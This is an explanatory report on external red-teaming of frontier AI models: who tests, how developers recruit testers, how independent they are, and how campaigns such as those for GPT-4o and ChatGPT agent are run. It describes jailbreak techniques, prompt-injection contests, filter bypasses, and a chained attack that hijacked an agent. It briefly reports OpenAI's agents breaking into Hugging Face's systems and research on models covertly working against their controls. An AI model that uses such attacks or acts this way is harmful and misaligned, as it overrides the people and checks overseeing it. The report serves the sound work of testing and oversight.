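# External red-teaming of frontier AI models: who tests, what is covered, and how results are reported

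## What external red-teaming is, and how it differs from other tests

In external red-teaming, a company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) model has outsiders deliberately attack it to find harmful behaviour and weaknesses in its protections. Developers usually report this work publicly in a few lines of a longer document. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), which covers a voice-capable model, begins its description of the work by reporting that there were more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

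A reader could conclude from that sentence that people attacked the model in all 45 languages, that fraud in Yoruba got as much attention as fraud in English, or that the model must be fairly safe because 100 people tested it. Whether the counts support any of these conclusions depends on what the testers did, which version of the model they used, and who decided that something had gone wrong. It also depends on what "red-teaming" means, since people use the word for several kinds of test.

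### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems. Governments set up the report, a survey of research, after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Under this definition, a model stops being a frontier model once newer systems are sufficiently more capable, so GPT-4o qualified in August 2024 but would not now.

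Red-teaming is a deliberate search for problems in a system by people or programs acting as its adversaries. Suppose a shopping assistant has been told that its user is 14. A tester who tries one wording after another until the assistant orders a firearm is red-teaming it. Definitions differ on which problems count. Bengio and colleagues include vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. *What is Red Teaming?*, a 2023 paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also includes harmful capabilities.

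External red-teaming is done by people whom the developer does not employ, such as the 41 researchers and industry professionals OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4. Internal red-teaming is done by the developer's own employees. For example, more than 50 Microsoft experts tested the Bing Chat search assistant before its release, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Whether testers count as internal or external depends on whose product is being considered, since the same Microsoft staff were external to OpenAI, which had built the GPT-4 model underlying Bing Chat.

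A campaign is one round of testing with a stated model version, scope, group of testers and period. A developer's external red-teaming programme is its standing arrangements for running campaigns with outsiders. Testers often work on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training, so the version they attack may not be the one the public gets.

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a person from a recording of their voice, and added a separate classifier, a filter that sorts content, to block the audio if the model's own voice drifted from the preset ones. Monitoring user accounts is also a safeguard. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user who is refused a scam letter might get it by presenting it as part of a play.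 A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across most requests in a risk area.

A system card, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4o, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. System cards often give an attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, a written rule or another model. If 1,000 attempts lead to 30 forbidden purchases, the ASR is 3%.

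### Four tests that resemble it

On a benchmark, every model answers the same fixed questions, so the scores can be compared directly. For example, OpenAI tested several of its models on 520 school-science questions translated into Yoruba. GPT-4o answered 65.8% correctly and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 27.3%. In red-teaming, the tester's next question depends on the model's last answer. Bengio and colleagues count this as the method's main advantage, since testers can tailor their inputs to the particular system and look for its worst behaviour. They also report doubts about whether red-teaming gives reproducible results, because the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all affect the results. A difference between two red-team results may therefore come from the models or from the teams.

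A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best. The GPT-4o card contains sample tasks from METR, an outside organisation that measures how well models work on their own. They range from converting a data file, which takes a human expert 5 to 55 minutes, to training a classifier of monkey sounds, which takes about 945 minutes. None of these tasks is designed to get past a safeguard, so METR's work was external testing but not red-teaming.

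Developers themselves blur the line between red-teaming and capability evaluation. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for help with biological weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum presents this as a case of red-teaming. Anthropic taught the experts how to jailbreak the model and gave them an interface without its usual monitoring. It wanted to measure the model's knowledge, so the exercise is better read as a capability evaluation that used jailbreaks. The distinction affects what it would mean if the experts found nothing. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have refused to reveal it during the test, in which case a better jailbreak could still extract it.

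An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers give one group the model and a comparable group only a baseline, such as ordinary internet access, then compare how they do on the same task. Red-teaming alone has no second group, so it cannot show whether a jailbreak's alarming output adds anything to what a search engine would have found. Anthropic concluded from the biosecurity work that future models without mitigations could speed up a bad actor relative to existing tools such as search engines. That is a claim about uplift, but it rested on expert probing of the model, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions no group that worked from a search engine alone.

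An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or a system complies with a standard, policy or procedure. An auditor needs that standard before starting, whereas red-teamers can work without one and may well report a harm that no rule covers. According to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI staff work out after a campaign which findings fall under an existing policy, and for the rest they decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. A description of red-teaming in a system card is not evidence that anyone has audited the developer. An audit might instead check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its own safety framework. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of that kind and no standard form for them.

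### A contest that turns into a benchmark

Prize contests blur these distinctions somewhat. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI invited outsiders to attack 22 models working as agents, which could use simulated tools and act on a user's behalf. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 got an agent to break its rules.

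This was external red-teaming under any of the definitions above. Contestants saw each response immediately and could change their approach, and prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks. But the red-teaming was narrow, because the organisers had chosen 44 scenarios and defined success in each one in advance. Contestants could find new ways to cause known harms but had little reason to look for harms that nobody had listed.

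The contest tested whether the agents would place orders they should refuse. They could easily place an order, so it was not much of a capability evaluation. It looks more like an audit, since the agents had explicit policies to follow and every successful attack broke one. But the organisers wrote those policies for the simulation, and contestants were looking for any breach rather than checking a developer's conduct against a standard.

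The organisers then built a fixed benchmark from the successful attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter automated judge and sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. The resulting 4,700 attacks form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They ran it on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten.

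At this stage nobody is adapting attacks to the model being tested, so ART is a benchmark despite its name. Each attack is in the set because it once worked, so a high success rate on a new model shows that old attacks carry over. A low rate shows only that these particular attacks no longer work, which a developer could achieve by training against them. The organisers planned to keep the leaderboard private for roughly this reason.

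Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later contest on the same platform, in which contestants hid instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They note that newer attacks, which adapt to a defence, have easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The 464 contestants produced 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers again made a benchmark from a selection of the attacks, this time 2,679. Their remedy for outdated attacks is to keep holding the contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It is therefore sensible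 to check whether a figure from these contests comes from live attackers or from a replay of their earlier successful attacks.

### Where the practice comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, with independent evaluators playing the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to guard against groupthink.

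Majumdar and colleagues think that AI developers have adopted only a small part of this tradition. A military red team could question whether a plan made sense at all, whereas AI red-teamers mostly look for ways to make an already built system misbehave. OpenAI gave outsiders early versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which helps a little, but those models had already been built.

OpenAI says its external testing of frontier models began with the launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. That August it began recruiting the 41 experts who tested GPT-4, in fields ranging from fairness and education to nuclear risks. Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried a method without human attackers, in which one language model wrote questions, a chatbot based on the company's Gopher model answered them, and an automated scorer identified the harmful replies. By 2023 the term "red-teaming" had spread well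 beyond the laboratories. The hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, and a US executive order on AI defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, often "in collaboration with developers of AI".

### What OpenAI wants from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red-teaming. The first is to discover new risks. GPT-4o's testers, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Testers of a DALL-E system found "visual synonyms", a category of prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. The third is to add outside expertise, as when scientists helped judge how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological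 experiments. The fourth is independent assessment, which Ahmad and colleagues say makes results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

These aims call for different kinds of testing, and no single headcount or success rate can reflect them all. Testers looking for new risks need time and freedom to explore, and one useful finding may justify the whole campaign, no matter how many other attempts fail. Stress-testing a safeguard requires a defined target and many attempts, and the success rate is informative in that case.

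Independent assessment is harder to define because it depends on who does the testing and who sets the terms. Ahmad and colleagues give examples of the other purposes but not of this one. They say that internal teams generally make the first decisions about which areas to test, because they know the model best, and that OpenAI decides which versions the testers see and writes their instructions. Outsiders can then refine or extend the list of areas. This seems a reasonable way to organise a search, but it leaves independence as a matter of degree, which depends on who the testers are and how the company chose them.

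## Who counts as an outside tester, and how developers recruit them

Outside testers can be hobbyists who jailbreak chatbots for prize money, civil servants in London, or companies that earn most of their revenue from AI developers. They get access to models in different ways, and each way favours some people over others.

### Open calls

OpenAI used to recruit outside experts separately before each major release. In 2023 it set up a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network, and invited experts to apply. OpenAI (2023) listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, child safety and steganography (hiding messages). Applicants did not need experience with AI. The selection criteria included expertise in a relevant field, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI gave priority to a wide range of countries and fields.

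Joining OpenAI's network did not guarantee any testing work. OpenAI picks members for each project, and it warned applicants that it would not contact everyone about every opportunity. Some might work as little as 5 to 10 hours in a year, so the size of the network is a poor guide to how much testing took place. OpenAI pays members for time spent on a project, although the call gave no rate, and the work falls under a non-disclosure agreement, sometimes indefinitely.

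A call like this suits people who have recognised expertise, some free time and no objection to secrecy. OpenAI said that members could still publish their own research, but academics and journalists who want to write about what they find in the model have good reason not to apply. The call was also limited to people who heard about it before applications closed on 1 December 2023.

### Specialist firms and research groups

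Developers use outside organisations for tests that need a team with its own tools and methods. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research among the groups it had worked with. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. For cybersecurity, OpenAI uses Irregular, a firm that runs "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item.

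When a developer recruits testers through an outside organisation, the developer chooses the organisation and the organisation usually chooses the people, mostly out of public view. Some organisations charge for the work and others do not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of such assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, which is narrower than an open-ended search. A developer that already worries about cyberattacks will hire a cybersecurity firm, but this route will probably miss fraud in Yoruba, because no organisation is an obvious choice to test for it.

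### Government institutes

The two institutes that appear most often in OpenAI's accounts are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both. The institutes' staff work for their governments, so the developer does not hire the individual testers, but it decides whether to give the institute access and what to show it.

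TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives an example of outside testing in 2025. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, before and after its release. UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, with weekly meetings and access to material that ordinary users never see. Because the work continued beyond a single round of tests, the testers could follow up on what they found.

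The two institutes belong to wealthy, mainly English-speaking countries, and their work for OpenAI concerned threats that national security officials care about. These accounts describe no comparable arrangement with regulators in other countries, such as Nigeria or Indonesia, however many people there use the model. The agreements are also voluntary, so an institute presumably cannot insist on access that a developer refuses.

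### Contests and bounties

A contest is open to almost anyone and pays for results. A bounty works in much the same way but usually has no fixed end. The developer publishes what counts as a valid finding and pays people who report one.

The largest source of contest testers is the Arena, the platform where Gray Swan ran the agent contests described earlier. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition, put the number of users at about 15,000 in spring 2026, and by December the reported figure was over 23,000. One user, Kameron Bettridge, is a 23-year-old security engineer at a games company who began jailbreaking models for fun. In almost a year he took part in more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge.

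The platform's total is much larger than the turnout for any one contest. Almost 2,000 people took part in the first and 464 in the second. In a system card, "a community of 15,000 testers" would mean a pool of possible recruits, much like the members of OpenAI's network.

Contests don't require credentials, so organisers can find talented attackers whom they would miss with an open call for experts. Contests are worse at attracting people who need a guaranteed wage. Prizes also go only to failures on the organisers' list, so a nurse who can tell that a model's advice on drug doses is subtly dangerous may have little reason to enter.

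Contestants who test a developer's model also supply Gray Swan with training data. Gray Swan uses the data to train Shade, an automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful requests and responses, and it sells both products to companies.

### University networks and Microsoft's alliance

In the last week of July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist knowledge, several languages or regional understanding, and that no single internal team has all of these. The alliance combines research grants with a network of testers, which are easy to confuse because both carry the "red team" name.

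The grants went to 18 university labs on six continents as unrestricted gifts. Microsoft's announcement gives no amounts, but NYU reports a gift of $25,000 to its Alignment Research Group (NYU, 2026), and Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington received the same sum (Pistorius, 2026). If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000, though the other gifts may have been larger or smaller. A $25,000 gift is probably less than the yearly cost of one doctoral student in the United States.

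According to Microsoft, some of the labs study how people can attack, manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. NYU's group works on longer-term concerns about deploying highly capable models. Emily Tseng's lab in Washington studies digital safety and technology's role in people's relationships and everyday lives. Neither university mentions testing a Microsoft model.

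Microsoft's gifts do not require labs to test its models. Microsoft says it made the gifts unrestricted because it did not want to steer the research towards product requirements or fixed deliverables. A lab could spend the money well without using a Microsoft product. Microsoft also says it is funding "the development of new AI safety assessments", some of which may later be used to test its models.

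Microsoft plans to draw its testers from a separate network of specialists, who can take part directly in its red-teaming. It wants researchers, practitioners and regional experts who understand particular types of attack, languages, cultural contexts or technical fields. This is the part of EXTRA that might find fraud in Yoruba. But Microsoft said in July that it was still building the network, and it did not say how many people had joined, how it chose them or what it paid. For now, "18 labs on six continents" describes where Microsoft sent research money, so it shouldn't be counted as testing in 18 places.

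Microsoft also says little about how it chose the labs, except that it wanted to support researchers already working on difficult questions in AI safety, a criterion that favours established groups. Personal connections may help too. Tseng had come to Washington that spring from a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's safety work. But hers is one case out of 18 and does not show how the others were chosen, and a company will naturally know its former researchers. The list also extends well beyond the usual American universities. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, in India, hopes the alliance will draw attention to local risks in places with few resources and to work in smaller academic settings.

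### What "independent" can mean

These testers are all external, but they are not equally independent. To judge a tester's independence, it helps to ask separately who pays for the work, who sets its scope, who grants access and who may publish the results.

A single label such as "independent" doesn't show both whether a tester chose its own tests and whether it was free to publish the results. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own suite of software tasks, using access provided by OpenAI. METR (2026) calls this an "independent external evaluation", but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information.

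Government institutes have a different mix of independence, since the state employs the testers but the developer still controls access. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network have little independence on any of the four questions, because OpenAI pays them, picks the project, provides the model and binds them to secrecy. A serious flaw they find is still real, but favourable results are harder to trust because a reader can't tell whether the testers looked in the right places or whether somebody left out the bad findings.

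Payment may not be the most important of the four, though it is the easiest to ask about. A paid tester who can look anywhere and publish anything would tell the public more than a volunteer who sees a selected sample and needs permission to discuss it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, adds questions about duration, timing and what happens when evaluators find something urgent. It recommends continuous assessment inside the company, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

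### A testing firm with a co-founder on the board

Gray Swan is hard to classify as an outside tester of OpenAI's models because one of its founders helps oversee OpenAI. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University, started Gray Swan in 2023. Forbes BiH reports that OpenAI became its first customer within a month of its launch and used its technology to jailbreak the o1 family of models. In 2024 Kolter joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees OpenAI. He chairs its safety and security committee, which supervises major model launches.

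Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's governance, cites Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Kolter therefore helps decide whether OpenAI may release a model, and he also co-founded a company that OpenAI pays to test its models. In 2023 OpenAI asked individual applicants to its Red Teaming Network to have no conflicts of interest, and someone in Kolter's position probably would not have qualified.

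Gray Swan also works for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance. This mitigates the conflict of interest because the company does not depend on OpenAI alone, although AI laboratories together provide most of its revenue. The Arena's contestants also hold no board seats and earn money by breaking models, but they use a platform that Gray Swan runs. The seriousness of the conflict would depend largely on whether Kolter steps aside when the committee considers his company's results, which Forbes BiH does not report. Gray Swan's results are still external evidence about OpenAI's models, but anyone who calls them independent should also mention Kolter's board seat.

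### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tried a much closer arrangement. Each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the internal system that monitors the company's models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour their developers did not intend. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

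OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from it. In some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could independently disclose what the developer had redacted. They could not do so this time, so readers of the summary cannot judge how much the redactions matter. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report, they also said the pilot was never meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system.

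This arrangement gave deep access but narrow publication rights. It may be very useful to OpenAI, which gets detailed criticism from people who know the subject. The public benefits much less, and has to trust that two researchers would have objected if the summary had become misleading.

A lack of time can restrict a tester as much as secrecy can. METR also took part in a separate investigation that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three investigators had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement much worse than that of human researchers.

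### The embedded assessors of November 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff.

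The four agreements differ considerably. The payment terms below come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Most of the rest comes from announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely.

| Assessor | What it examines | Payment from OpenAI | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Yes | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
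| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Yes | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewards) | No, but may accept computing or API credits | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No, but may accept computing or API credits | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

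Only some of these projects are red-teaming. Apollo will try to provoke bad behaviour and METR will search for it. Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI has already designed, which is closer to an audit. Zvi thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, which is a fair description because the project is paid and its main audience is the client.

Payment is a weak guide here too. METR takes no fee and can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Apollo takes a fee and has negotiated the most detailed publication rights that have been publicly described. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the group's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, lists the grounds on which OpenAI may withhold information: technical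 infeasibility, security risks and intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable.

Similar rules apply to Apollo's two planned public reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how they affect what it was able to conclude. This is an improvement, because METR and Redwood had no equivalent right to disclose redactions that summer. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's safety and security committee, which Kolter chairs, will also see the full reports and can speak to the assessors directly.

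Access to staff has drawn the most criticism. Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors approached by an employee who is not on the approved list must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

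Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but Apollo's own published terms support the central complaint by confirming that OpenAI controls much of the access. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

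The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without the company's approval. Still, no law required OpenAI to sign the agreements, and they give outsiders information about training and internal use that testers in a contest or an open call do not get.

Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack necessary access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Limited access may already be a problem, according to a 4 December report by a small news outlet, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. If that happens,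 the agreement at least allows Apollo to tell the public why.

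## How a testing campaign is run

Few outside testers get access close to what OpenAI gave its embedded assessors. Most join a campaign, attack a model version the developer has picked, and report what they find. Ahmad and colleagues break an OpenAI campaign into four steps: staff choose the testers, choose the model versions, prepare the interface and instructions, and turn the results into data and tests. A campaign also requires deciding beforehand which harms to look for, then fixing the problems afterwards and checking that the fixes work.

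OpenAI's red-teaming campaign for GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024 and covered a wide range of harms. Its 2025 biology campaign for ChatGPT agent was much narrower, and OpenAI published a count of the findings.

### Deciding what to look for

Threat modelling means working out in advance who might cause harm with a model, to whom, and how. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI can base this on early test results, known problem areas under its content policies, and the uses it expects. Ideally, testers have a question to answer for each area. In medicine, they might ask whether the model invents more citations than before. Priorities also depend on the product. For GPT-4 they included the natural sciences and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 OpenAI worried more about misleading pictures and bias.

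GPT-4o could listen and speak, so OpenAI asked its testers to pay particular attention to risks from audio. Their brief was otherwise broad and included violent content, fraud, copyright, and the model's guesses about a speaker's personal traits.

For ChatGPT agent, human testers worked only on biological risk and on prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack from the second Gray Swan contest. The biological threat model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers novices who want to make a known biological threat and experts whom the model might help directly. OpenAI worked with outside experts to map the stages an attacker would go through, and marked the steps that the attacker could not easily skip and where AI would help most.

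OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would let someone keep getting answers, and relied partly on banning suspicious accounts before their users got far. This plan is reasonable if the assumption holds, but if one good answer were enough to do serious damage, a search for universal jailbreaks could miss the most important failure.

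The threat model also determines who is useful as a tester. For one campaign, OpenAI chose 16 people from its Red Teaming Network, all with a PhD relevant to biosafety and experience of earlier biology campaigns. Such people need little training, but they may submit variations on attacks they have tried before. For a campaign on GPT-5 soon afterwards, OpenAI chose about half the testers for their substantial experience of attacking its models and the rest for their background in computational biology.

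### Which version the testers attack

A tester who gets an early checkpoint without safeguards can find out what information the model can provide and how it behaves without them. Testing early also gives the developer time to respond. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that the findings may be out of date by release if the model has since become more capable or gained new protections. Testing the finished product avoids this problem and shows which risks remain, although it leaves less time to fix them.

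Some testers get access to more than either version of the model. For its work on biological misuse, UK AISI received "helpful-only" models, which lack certain guardrails, and prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards. It also saw OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitoring models' chain of thought, the notes a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI switched off some protections and its account bans during testing so that the institute could probe one part of the system at a time.

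This kind of access speeds up the search, but a tester's success doesn't show that a real attacker would succeed as easily. An attacker can't read the monitor's reasoning and may lose the account after a few suspicious requests. OpenAI says that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach. They are still worth fixing, since an attacker might reach them more slowly.

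Account bans also need testing. During the ChatGPT agent campaign, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every tester active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, but the testers' job was to send dangerous biology requests, and a patient attacker who spread a few requests over several accounts would be harder to spot.

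### GPT-4o's four phases

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers a series of versions as the model developed. The table follows the four phases in OpenAI's system card.

| Phase | Testers | Model version | What went in and came out | Interface and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Internal tool; one question and one answer |
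| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards | Audio, images and text in; audio and text out | Internal tool; single and multiple turns |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates, with improved safeguards | Audio, images and text in; all three out | Internal tool; multiple turns |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | iPhone app; multiple turns in real time |

The ten testers in the first phase could discover surprising abilities early, but they could not find failures that take several turns to develop, such as a model that refuses a request and then complies under pressure. Testers in the fourth phase could find such failures, and only they used the app, where people talk to the model in real time.

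The last phase did not cover everything the earlier ones had. The fourth-phase model produced only audio, so testers had to look for harmful images in phase three. The app also gave testers no access to the application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own programs to the model. External testing of the API was still continuing when OpenAI published the card in August. Reporting only that "testers had access from March to June" would omit these limits.

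### Instructions and interfaces

Open-ended instructions suit a search for unknown problems, while set tasks make results easier to compare but narrow what testers look for. The instructions for the biology testers on ChatGPT agent combined the two approaches. Each tester chose a scoring rubric based on a route to harm in the threat model and tried to get the highest score, but was free to choose the method.

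OpenAI set a narrower task in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened on the day the agent launched. Participants had to find one universal jailbreak that would get the agent to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. Success is easy to define in a challenge like this, but, as in the prize contests, participants had little reason to look for anything else.

The interface also affects what testers can do. In a chat window, a tester sees roughly what a customer would see and can follow up on an odd reply. Through an API, the tester can write a program that sends hundreds of variations of a request, which is useful for attacks that work only occasionally. OpenAI used both for GPT-5, along with an internal testing platform.

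In one GPT-5 campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. Their interface showed answers from GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3 model side by side, without revealing which was which, to guard against testers favouring the new model. OpenAI reports that testers judged GPT-5's answer the safer of the two about 65% of the time, though both answers could have been dangerous.

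Another group of 19, all with a PhD in a biology field, used the API for ten days. They shared discoveries in a Slack channel, which made it easier to build on each other's attacks but meant that their reports were not 19 independent attempts. In about 380 hours they reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or about one every eight hours. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information useful for making a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.

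### What counts as a finding

Testers usually record the conversation, the type of harm, how serious they think it is, and why. Staff may need the conversation to reproduce the problem and the explanation to see what is wrong with a technical answer that looks harmless.

The 16 biology testers of ChatGPT agent made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe. They flagged another 69 that seemed safe but deserved a second look, including 25 in which the agent had refused a harmless request. Sixteen of these 179 submissions had rubric scores above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. OpenAI says that before release it either patched each one or decided after manual review that the content was allowed.

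OpenAI does not say how many of the 16 fell into each group, so the number of real security holes could be anywhere from none to 16. Some of the remaining 163 submissions may also have contained part of what an attacker needs. OpenAI set the threshold and made the final decision. A prompt-injection test of GPT-5 shows a similar drop, from 47 reported findings to 10 that OpenAI calls notable. Filtering is unavoidable because testers submit duplicates and false alarms, but a count of "findings" depends heavily on whether it is made before or after filtering.

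Testers sometimes find behaviour that no policy covers. GPT-4o, for example, occasionally answered in the user's own voice. This raised concerns about impersonation and fraud, but the users in these cases hadn't asked for an imitation and might simply have found it unsettling. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI treated it partly as a question of how the product should behave. OpenAI specified that the assistant should keep to its preset voices, which gave engineers a rule to enforce and testers a standard to check against.

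### Fixing the problem and trying again

To stop GPT-4o from using unapproved voices, OpenAI trained it on examples that used the approved ones. As a backup, it used the audio classifier described earlier, which also ends the conversation when it detects the wrong voice. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can still switch to another voice, so users depend on the classifier to catch it.

UK AISI tested ChatGPT agent in four rounds of attack and repair. It found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. Over the longer collaboration, which also covered GPT-5, the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's engineering or policy enforcement, and others to more training for a classifier. Anthropic, which has also worked with UK AISI and CAISI to test its safeguards, found that such partnerships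 work best when the technical teams cooperate closely.

More time can also help testers show that a flaw is serious. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that it at first thought attackers couldn't use. After further work, it combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. An intruder could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. A team with only a few days of access might have dismissed the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

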